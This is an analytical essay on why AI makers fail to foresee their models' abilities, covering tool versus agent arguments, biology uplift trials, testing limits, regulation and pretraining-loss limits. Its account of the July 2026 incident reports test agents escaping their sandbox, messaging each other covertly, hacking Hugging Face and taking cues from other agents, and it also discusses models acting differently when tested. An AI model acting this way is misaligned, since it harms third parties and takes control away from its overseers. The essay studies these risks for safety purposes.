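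An AI system's answers can also have effects that nobody asked for. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of route-planning apps, which control no cars or traffic lights but change the traffic because so many drivers follow their directions. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

Suppose 4,000 people drive to a city every morning by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes n/100 minutes when n people use it, and a motorway, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes

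2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

An app then finds a short lane joining the two narrow roads, which takes almost no time to drive. The first people to use it need only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so the app recommends it to everyone. Once all 4,000 drivers use it, the journey takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

Everyone now loses 15 minutes a day. But a driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so the app's advice to each driver is still correct. Someone who checked its answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

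### The case for tools, and why people build agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI should work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. He called such a system a tool. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this argument, which was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

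Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps and so choose the tool version. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users, because a tool has no goal that tricking them would serve. He expected even very advanced tools to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw advantages in oracles too. According to Gwern's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, some oracles are easy to confine and some answers are easy to check. For instance, it is hard to factor a very large number but easy to check the factors by multiplying them. However, Bostrom warned that people can misuse even a safe, perfectly confined oracle. This objection matters most for unforeseen abilities because it applies even if the system has no goals of its own.

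Many answers are also much harder to check than a multiplication. A summary can leave out a plan's main drawback or make the plan look better than it is, and people check less as they come to trust a system. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers a day and one in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake. If reviewers catch 90% of those ten mistakes, one still gets through every day.

Gwern's first reply is that people will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more to them. Suppose an AI system takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to approve it. Removing the person would double the speed. If a later system prepares the decision in three seconds, removing the person would make the process about 100 times as fast. So the incentive to remove human approval grows as the system improves. Gwern adds that people usually want a result rather than advice,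 just as someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything they have. That includes the AI system itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Gwern has turned out to be largely right about what people would build. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies are deliberately making agents because customers want them. Karnofsky's separation of the two steps also implies that turning a tool into an agent is easy. If the only difference is whether a program displays the answer or carries it out, a customer can write the missing part in an afternoon.

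None of this refutes Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. Gwern puts more weight on a second argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, partly because they can choose which data to learn from. The evidence for that is more mixed, because language models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed text, without acting. Reinforcement learning has since added a great deal, though.

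### When a user gains a skill

An ability can become power when a user gains a skill they lacked, when software gives the model access to something, or when many copies of the model work together. How much a user gains depends on what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with ladders and gates.

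CSIS counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and a ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff, equipment and other resources they can use to reach it. Suppose the gate is ten rungs up and an AI system adds three rungs to the ladder. A state laboratory that already has eight can now reach the gate, but a novice with two still can't.

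The ladder picture is a little too simple because it treats resources as interchangeable, when often more of one can't make up for a lack of another. CSIS itself notes that someone may learn about uranium enrichment from a model but cannot get centrifuges or uranium from it.

#### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

CSIS cites two biology studies that together show how far an ability can be from power. In one, AISI had people without expertise write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some could use frontier models and others only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

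Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, 54% would succeed with a model. If 2% would succeed with the internet alone, about 9% would succeed with a model. AISI scores AI-written protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. It has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

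Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual filters against dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

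The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. But the trial is good evidence against a benefit as large as the one AISI found for writing. A benefit that large would have meant about 19 people finishing with AI instead of four, which is well outside the trial's margin of error.

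AI seemed to provide a smaller benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger benefit, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish.

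Part of the explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and observation that come with practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices did not know enough to notice such mistakes or ask good follow-up questions.

People with some training may therefore gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. CSIS describes a case involving much greater expertise, in which researchers used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and obtained 16 that worked. These researchers already had a laboratory and the skill to use it. A company that tested its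 model only on novices would learn little about what the model could do for such experts.

The trial also provides little evidence about today's models, and laboratory results are slow to collect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new model or an existing one. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Its laboratory trials, which it plans to use for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

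### When software gives a model access

A model does not always need the user to do the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers connected OpenAI's o4-mini to a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The model wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and successfully ran it on the robot. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues could also use o4-mini, and DNA assembly was one of the tasks they struggled with. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a machine can supply some of what the novices lacked. Someone still has to own the robot and stock it with materials.

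A model doesn't need a robot body to hack, because its output can go straight to a computer. Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws in real software into working attacks, but only because Anthropic had connected it to programs that ran its code. Similarly, a model that can write a correct payment instruction can't move money until somebody gives it access to an account. The person who gives it access may never have read the makers' test results, and the makers may never learn that it has access.

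### When many copies work together

Training a frontier model is expensive, but its owner can then run many copies. If the copies work separately, they are like repeated attempts by one model. They can achieve much more if they share what they find.

Suppose a task has five steps, and each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success. A copy of the model that gets one attempt at each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the task. If 1,000 copies try separately, there is about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every copy can continue from any step that one copy completes, each step takes ten attempts on average. The whole task then takes about 50 attempts, so 1,000 copies will almost certainly finish it, even though the model is no better at any step. Testers who ran the copies separately would have concluded that the task was practically out of reach.

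The calculation assumes that the copies can recognise a completed step and pass it on correctly. Real copies make mistakes and interfere with each other, so the advantage will usually be smaller.

### The break-in of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI called this an unprecedented cyber incident. It published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

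#### What OpenAI assigned and what the models did

OpenAI had given the models ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, a model must break into a piece of software in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards on its customers' models because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It gave them no direct access to the internet and intended each agent to work on its task alone. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

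The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had let them use to install software. They used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some then looked for the test's solutions elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

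The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so the agents that looked for help were mostly stuck on problems that may have had no solution. Much of the hacking was also pointless, because most of these agents already had the hidden answer. They had read about the test online and concluded that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra days of work did not improve their scores.

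The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Wiener had warned of this kind of delay in 1960, when he said that people might not understand a fast machine in time to step in.

#### What was ability and what was conduct

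OpenAI was testing its models because it knew they were good at hacking, but it had not foreseen that they could defeat the containment it had tested and approved. It also underestimated what they could do together. OpenAI trains agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and believes this training led to their unauthorised cooperation. By pooling their work and computing power, the agents achieved far more than OpenAI thinks any of them could have achieved alone.

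The decision to attack another company was unwanted conduct, which is a different problem from an unforeseen capability. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind it: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

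Some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, though they presumably had much the same abilities as the others. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. These additions make an attack much less likely but don't change the model's weights, so someone who removes them gets back a model that is both able and inclined to attack.

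The break-in required both the agents' skill and their tendency to go beyond their task. With less skill they would have tried and failed, and they would have stayed inside the test if they had kept to their task. CSIS also distinguishes ability from conduct, noting that a model can be dangerous while obeying its user, or disobedient without being dangerous.

#### What OpenAI learned

A company can fail to act on an ability it did not foresee, even after some of its employees have observed it. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that agents had been using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Within days, agents had found new ways to communicate and get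 out. CSIS calls this an alarming lack of precaution.

OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

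The test also exposed a conflict between measuring a model's full ability and keeping the test safe. To find the most a model can do, testers have good reason to remove its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time, but all of these make an unexpected ability more dangerous during the test. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also isolated its test environments more strictly and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. The models' conduct has been harder to fix. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

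## The argument that this ignorance is dangerous, premise by premise

A company can guard only against the abilities it knows about. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which a dangerous ability may appear without warning and go unnoticed, both during a model's development and after its release. Two other problems described in the paper make this one worse. It is difficult to stop a released model from causing harm, even when its makers know what it can do, and copies and imitations of a model spread quickly. A company may therefore not learn that it should have withheld a model until other people already have it.

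In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues did not think any released model had abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They worried that later models might, for example, escape human control by deceiving people or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wanted rules to cover any model that could have such abilities, because rules that applied only after the abilities were proven would come too late.

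Their reasoning, together with the evidence on forecasts and tests, gives an argument with four premises:

1. Makers fail to forecast some of a model's abilities.
2. Tests before release show only the least that a model can do.
3. Some of the abilities that makers miss are dangerous.
4. Someone can use a dangerous ability before the makers learn of it, and a release is hard to undo.

The conclusion is that makers cannot vouch for a model's safety from what they know about it. This doesn't mean any particular model is dangerous. A company could accept the whole argument and still release its model because it thinks the risk is small or relies on other protections. But it could not claim the model is safe on the grounds that its tests found nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of its own tests. CFG quotes it as saying it will not designate any AI system as "safe".

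### Whether better science could end the ignorance

Forecasting is a young science, so the failures so far might be temporary. Researchers can already predict some test scores from a model's loss, and in small models they have traced a sudden new ability to particular attention heads. In time they might be able to list a model's abilities before anyone trains it.

Some writers think that part of the ignorance is permanent. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict all of the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But by definition nobody is, so nobody can predict them all.

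The proof has a gap, because a weak chess player can find out a chess program's next move by running a copy of it. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that people can't predict every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict decisions better than chance, and concludes that AI can never be completely safe but can be made safer.

The proof also concerns what a system will do, which is different from what it is able to do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a top chess program, which makes moves that no person could predict but will generally do nothing except play chess. Its makers know what it is able to do without knowing what it will do. The makers of a language model can be in the opposite position. If they turn off the randomness in its output, they can run a prompt once and know how the model will answer it next time, but not what it could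 do with a prompt they haven't tried.

The same distinction matters for Yudkowsky's idea of *Vingean uncertainty*, in which people become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the program becomes more intelligent. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. To expect it to succeed, they also had to know that it was good at chess. Confidence about outcomes therefore depends on knowing the system's abilities, and makers of language models lack that knowledge.

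Not knowing what a system will do can still make people unsure what it can do. Yampolskiy discusses systems that know facts people don't and can use them to win in ways people would not have recognised as successful. To be sure a system cannot break out of a sealed test environment, its makers would have to rule out every way of escaping, including ways they can't imagine. This is easier in subjects that people understand well. Chemists understand ordinary chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no system, however clever, will use them to turn lead into gold, but nobody understands human psychology or a very large computer program that well.

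Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce a particular output. But this applies to ordinary software too, and engineers still prove useful things about particular programs. The theorem rules out a perfect universal test for abilities, but it doesn't prevent researchers from learning a great deal about one model.

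Nobody has shown that makers must always be ignorant of some abilities. *Keep the Future Human* calls the unpredictability of general AI "quite fundamental", because a model has to learn many different tasks to predict its training data well. That explains why makers get abilities they didn't ask for, but not why they could never learn to predict them. The argument requires only that makers are ignorant when they release a model, so better forecasts in ten years will not help with a model that comes out this year.

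### How much a clean test can show

CFG illustrates the limits of testing with the example of trying to prove that a model cannot lie. If the model doesn't lie in any of 100 tests, testers know only that it didn't lie in those 100 situations.

A critic could reply that this standard is too strict. No number of lorry crossings can prove that a bridge will never collapse, yet people sensibly drive over it. Tests can also give an upper limit on how often something happens. After 3,000 tests without a lie, testers could be about 95% confident that the model lies in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

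But these figures apply only to situations like those in the tests. No theory relates the prompts in a test to all other prompts in the way that engineering theory relates the lorries tried to lorries of other weights. Users also don't choose prompts at random. Suppose that one wording in 100,000 brings out a dangerous ability. Testers who try 3,000 wordings will probably miss it, but once a single user finds it and posts it online, everyone else can succeed on the first attempt.

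A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it hadn't treated the situation as a test. The audit examined the model's conduct, so it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides abilities, but it does make it harder to assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

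The critic is right about tasks that testers have studied with good elicitation and many attempts. The premise is strongest for tasks that nobody has tested.

### Whether makers can watch the dangerous abilities directly

Most unforeseen abilities are harmless. Anderljung and colleagues mention models that suddenly became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi, and the makers' failure to expect this put nobody in danger. Only a few kinds of ability could cause a catastrophe, so makers could ignore the rest and test thoroughly for the ability to help with weapons, to hack and to escape human control.

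A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that a model has 200 undiscovered abilities and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 33%

If makers test directly for the main dangers and find nine out of ten dangerous abilities that way, the chance that one remains undiscovered falls to about 4%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but testing for a short list of dangers can clearly remove much of the risk. This worked for Claude Mythos Preview, because hacking was on Anthropic's list and the company discovered how good the model was at it before deciding whether to sell the model.

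What remains is harder to deal with, partly because dangerous abilities often consist of useful ones. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who asked a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A drug company needs to predict toxicity to avoid it, so someone who tested the system might have recorded only that it worked well.

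A list of dangers can also include the right subject but omit the ability that matters. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned for agents working alone and underestimated what they could do together.

### How quickly an unknown ability could do harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the most important objection to the claim that someone could use an ability before the AI's makers learn of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an invention changes the world only after people have built products with it and organisations have learned to use them, which often takes decades. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and power stations adopt new tools especially slowly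 because mistakes there can do serious harm. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to notice an unexpected ability and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email filter that looks for suspicious links and senders can block the message whether a person or a model wrote it. This is a strong reply to the argument about ignorance, because such defences can work even if nobody foresaw the ability. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a model whose makers did not know it could hack.

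Slow adoption is less reassuring about people who want to cause harm. A hospital has to be sure that a tool works reliably, train its staff and satisfy regulators, whereas a criminal can try an attack a hundred times and needs only one success. The speed at which an average organisation adopts AI is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the fastest attacker will.

Anderljung and colleagues think that AI could eventually help people who repair software more than people who attack it, provided the repairers find the flaws first. Anthropic tried to give them this advantage by offering Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. It could do so only because it had already discovered the model's ability to find flaws. If attackers had discovered that ability first, they would have had the advantage.

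A company that keeps a model's weights private can at least withdraw it. The record collected by Anderljung and colleagues suggests that this doesn't always limit its spread:

- In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Users had posted them on several websites within a week.
- In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used answers from an OpenAI model to train LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, for less than $600. They took their model, Alpaca, offline because of its cost and concerns about safety, but left the code and instructions available.
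- In November 2022, a group released OpenFold, which was about as good at predicting the structure of proteins as AlphaFold 2, a system DeepMind had announced two years earlier.

These cases may not be typical, and some did a lot of good. The first shows that a leak can put a model beyond its makers' control almost immediately. Thieves could also take a model before its release. The premise therefore holds for open and stolen weights. It is weaker for a private model that its makers monitor closely, since they may notice and stop a dangerous use.

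### Whether the argument proves too much

Every technology surprises the people who make it. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody realised for more than forty years that they damaged the ozone layer. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a drug trial with 3,000 patients. If ignorance of this kind were a good reason not to release AI systems, it would seem to be a good reason not to release refrigerators and medicines either.

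This objection would be decisive against a ban on everything that might surprise us, but the argument's conclusion is only that makers can't vouch for safety from what they know. That is also true of drug companies, so regulators require trials in stages, starting with a few people, and collect reports of side effects after approval. The comparison with drugs therefore supports precautions for AI more than it undermines the argument.

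It also leaves out what is unusual about AI. Unlike a drug, an AI model can produce different effects when a request is reworded, and other people can download some models and add new capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the makers of a general-purpose model also can't identify all its users in advance, so safety rules for hospitals or power stations won't cover all of them. The argument is weaker for a narrow system, such as one that recommends videos, which is more like the refrigerator.

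### Precautions that allow for ignorance

Makers may be able to act safely even if they cannot know everything a model can do. Engineers, for example, build bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. It is unclear whether similar precautions work when nobody knows which ability will be the problem.

#### Safety margins

A safety margin, such as the buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest below a dangerous level of ability, has to cover both what tests missed and what people could add later:

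highest acceptable test score = danger level − elicitation gap − improvement before the next review

Suppose a company puts the danger level at 160 points on some index of ability. It thinks its tests may underestimate a model by 5 points, and that new techniques add 7 points a year to a finished model. If it reviews the model every six months, it should act when the model scores 160 − 5 − 3.5 = 151.5. If it reviews the model once a year, it should act at 148.

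This deals mainly with abilities that testers failed to bring out. It can also allow for forecast errors, if the company has some idea how large they are. It does little about abilities for which nobody has set a danger level. An average score can be a poor guide to a particular danger, as it was for Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits.

#### Repeated tests during training

Makers can also test a model during training. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, called for new tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had increased fourfold, and at least every three months. If a dangerous ability appears between two tests, the company finds out at the second one, before making the model any stronger.

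Makers don't need to forecast when an ability will arrive if they test for it often enough. As a related precaution, Anderljung and colleagues suggest avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations. But testing more often with the same poor prompts will keep missing the same ability, and a model that hides an ability in one test can hide it in the next.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group, watches what happens, and then gives it to more people. Suppose one user in 100,000 would stumble on a certain dangerous ability in the first month.

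| Users in the first month | Chance that somebody finds the ability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

With 1,000 users, the company will probably learn nothing about this ability, and it would be wrong to take their silence as evidence of safety. Small groups are good for finding abilities that come up often, but they find rare ones only if the company chooses people likely to look for them, such as security researchers.

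Staged release is the best precaution against abilities nobody tested for, because users have their own ideas about what to try. They may also find better prompts than the testers did. Ordinary use may even expose an ability that a model hides only in tests. Staged release works only while the company controls access, so it has to come before the company releases the weights.

#### Incident reports

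When an unexpected ability causes harm, a report can warn other companies whose models may have it too. Because reports show other makers what to look for and how, they help both with abilities that nobody thought to test for and with those that testers failed to bring out. But they don't help the first victims, and they work only if someone recognises what happened. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before it knew whose models were responsible.

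### What companies and the law require

The large AI companies have frameworks that combine several of these precautions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company names in advance certain abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough protection, such as helping people with basic training to create and deploy biological weapons. The company then says when it will test for them and how the results will affect development and release. Anthropic applied this approach when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had such an ability. These frameworks deal best with a known danger that arrives at an unforeseen time, and do much less about dangers that nobody named.

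The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 turn parts of this into public duties. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Those above 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
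| Danger levels | The company sets them and adds a safety margin | The company sets them and publishes its framework |
| Tests | During development, before release and afterwards | The company follows its own framework and publishes a summary with each new model |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

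The EU code addresses this ignorance more fully than SB 53 does. Its safety margins must allow for testers failing to bring out a model's full ability, and for improvements after the test. It also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which addresses abilities that nobody had listed. SB 53 mainly makes companies publish their precautions and follow them. It requires them to report certain serious incidents, but merely discovering a surprising new ability doesn't count as one.

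Neither set of rules is much use for a model it doesn't cover. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures, notes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. They would fall below SB 53's threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that threshold in any single training run. Since June, Anthropic has been urging lawmakers to lower such thresholds to 10^25.

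Rules that apply at release can also come too late, because companies use their best models internally first. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report of August 2026, describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company's report covered events only up to 15 July. By November, according to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, 6.9 points above its best released model. However, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

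Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that these evaluators will have access comparable to its own risk teams' and will check safety practices and report incidents. This should reduce the difference between what a company knows and what the public knows. It will help the company discover what it doesn't know itself only if the evaluators think of tests or methods that its staff missed.

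CFG doubts that any system based on testing for specific abilities will be enough, and suggests adding measures such as legal liability. A company that has to pay for the harm its model does, whether or not it knew of the ability, has a reason to look for abilities that no regulator has listed. But the company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the worst cases.

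### Limits tied to pretraining loss

Developers could limit how well a model predicts text without having to name the dangerous ability in advance. Pachocki proposed such limits when he published OpenAI's losses in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Developers would agree on a level of loss and other measurements, and promise not to go below that loss until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

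Pachocki does not know which new abilities will come with lower losses, and admits that "we may not be testing for them today." The proposal therefore targets both abilities that makers can't forecast and those they haven't thought to test for. Using loss is also practical because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and makers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan agrees that companies need to control the pace of AI development and that loss is useful as an early warning, but has three objections to using loss as the limit.

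The first is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A loss limit therefore does almost nothing about abilities that further training or better elicitation would bring out. Ivanov estimates that such a limit might at most halve the speed of progress, which he adds could be the right speed.

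Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. For instance, they could change how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this wouldn't hurt a company if the finished model worked just as well. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. By contrast, a company that wanted a worse score on a broad index of abilities would have to sell a worse product or deliberately underperform on the tests, which auditors have a better chance of detecting.

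Davidmanheim thinks that loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company sets out to sabotage it. Another problem, according to the post, is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Like OpenAI's own change of tokenizer, this changes the loss per token even when the models predict a file equally well, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments would not be hard.

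The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can strengthen bad behaviour. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. The average score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell with each increase in model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better for that reason.

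Better pretraining lowers a model's loss, and OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. This is a danger because it leaves less text to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger, so the third objection is the least certain of the three.

Companies could also keep improving their methods while they wait at a limit, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's position. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. The accumulated progress might all arrive at once when the pause ended, which could produce the kind of jump that makers find hardest to forecast. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or require a delay before companies use new models.

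Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures. An index of the finished model's abilities would cover some of what further training brings out. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring would address one way a model could hide things. Companies would also track how much of their AI research is done by AI. Dario Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait several days after training a new model before using it to develop more capable ones. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

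Any such pause needs a condition for ending it. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or will soon find out. If the condition were that a set of tests found nothing dangerous, it would have all the weaknesses of tests. Pachocki's suggestion of better monitoring has an advantage, because monitoring covers what a model does in use and might catch it using an ability that nobody had thought to test for.
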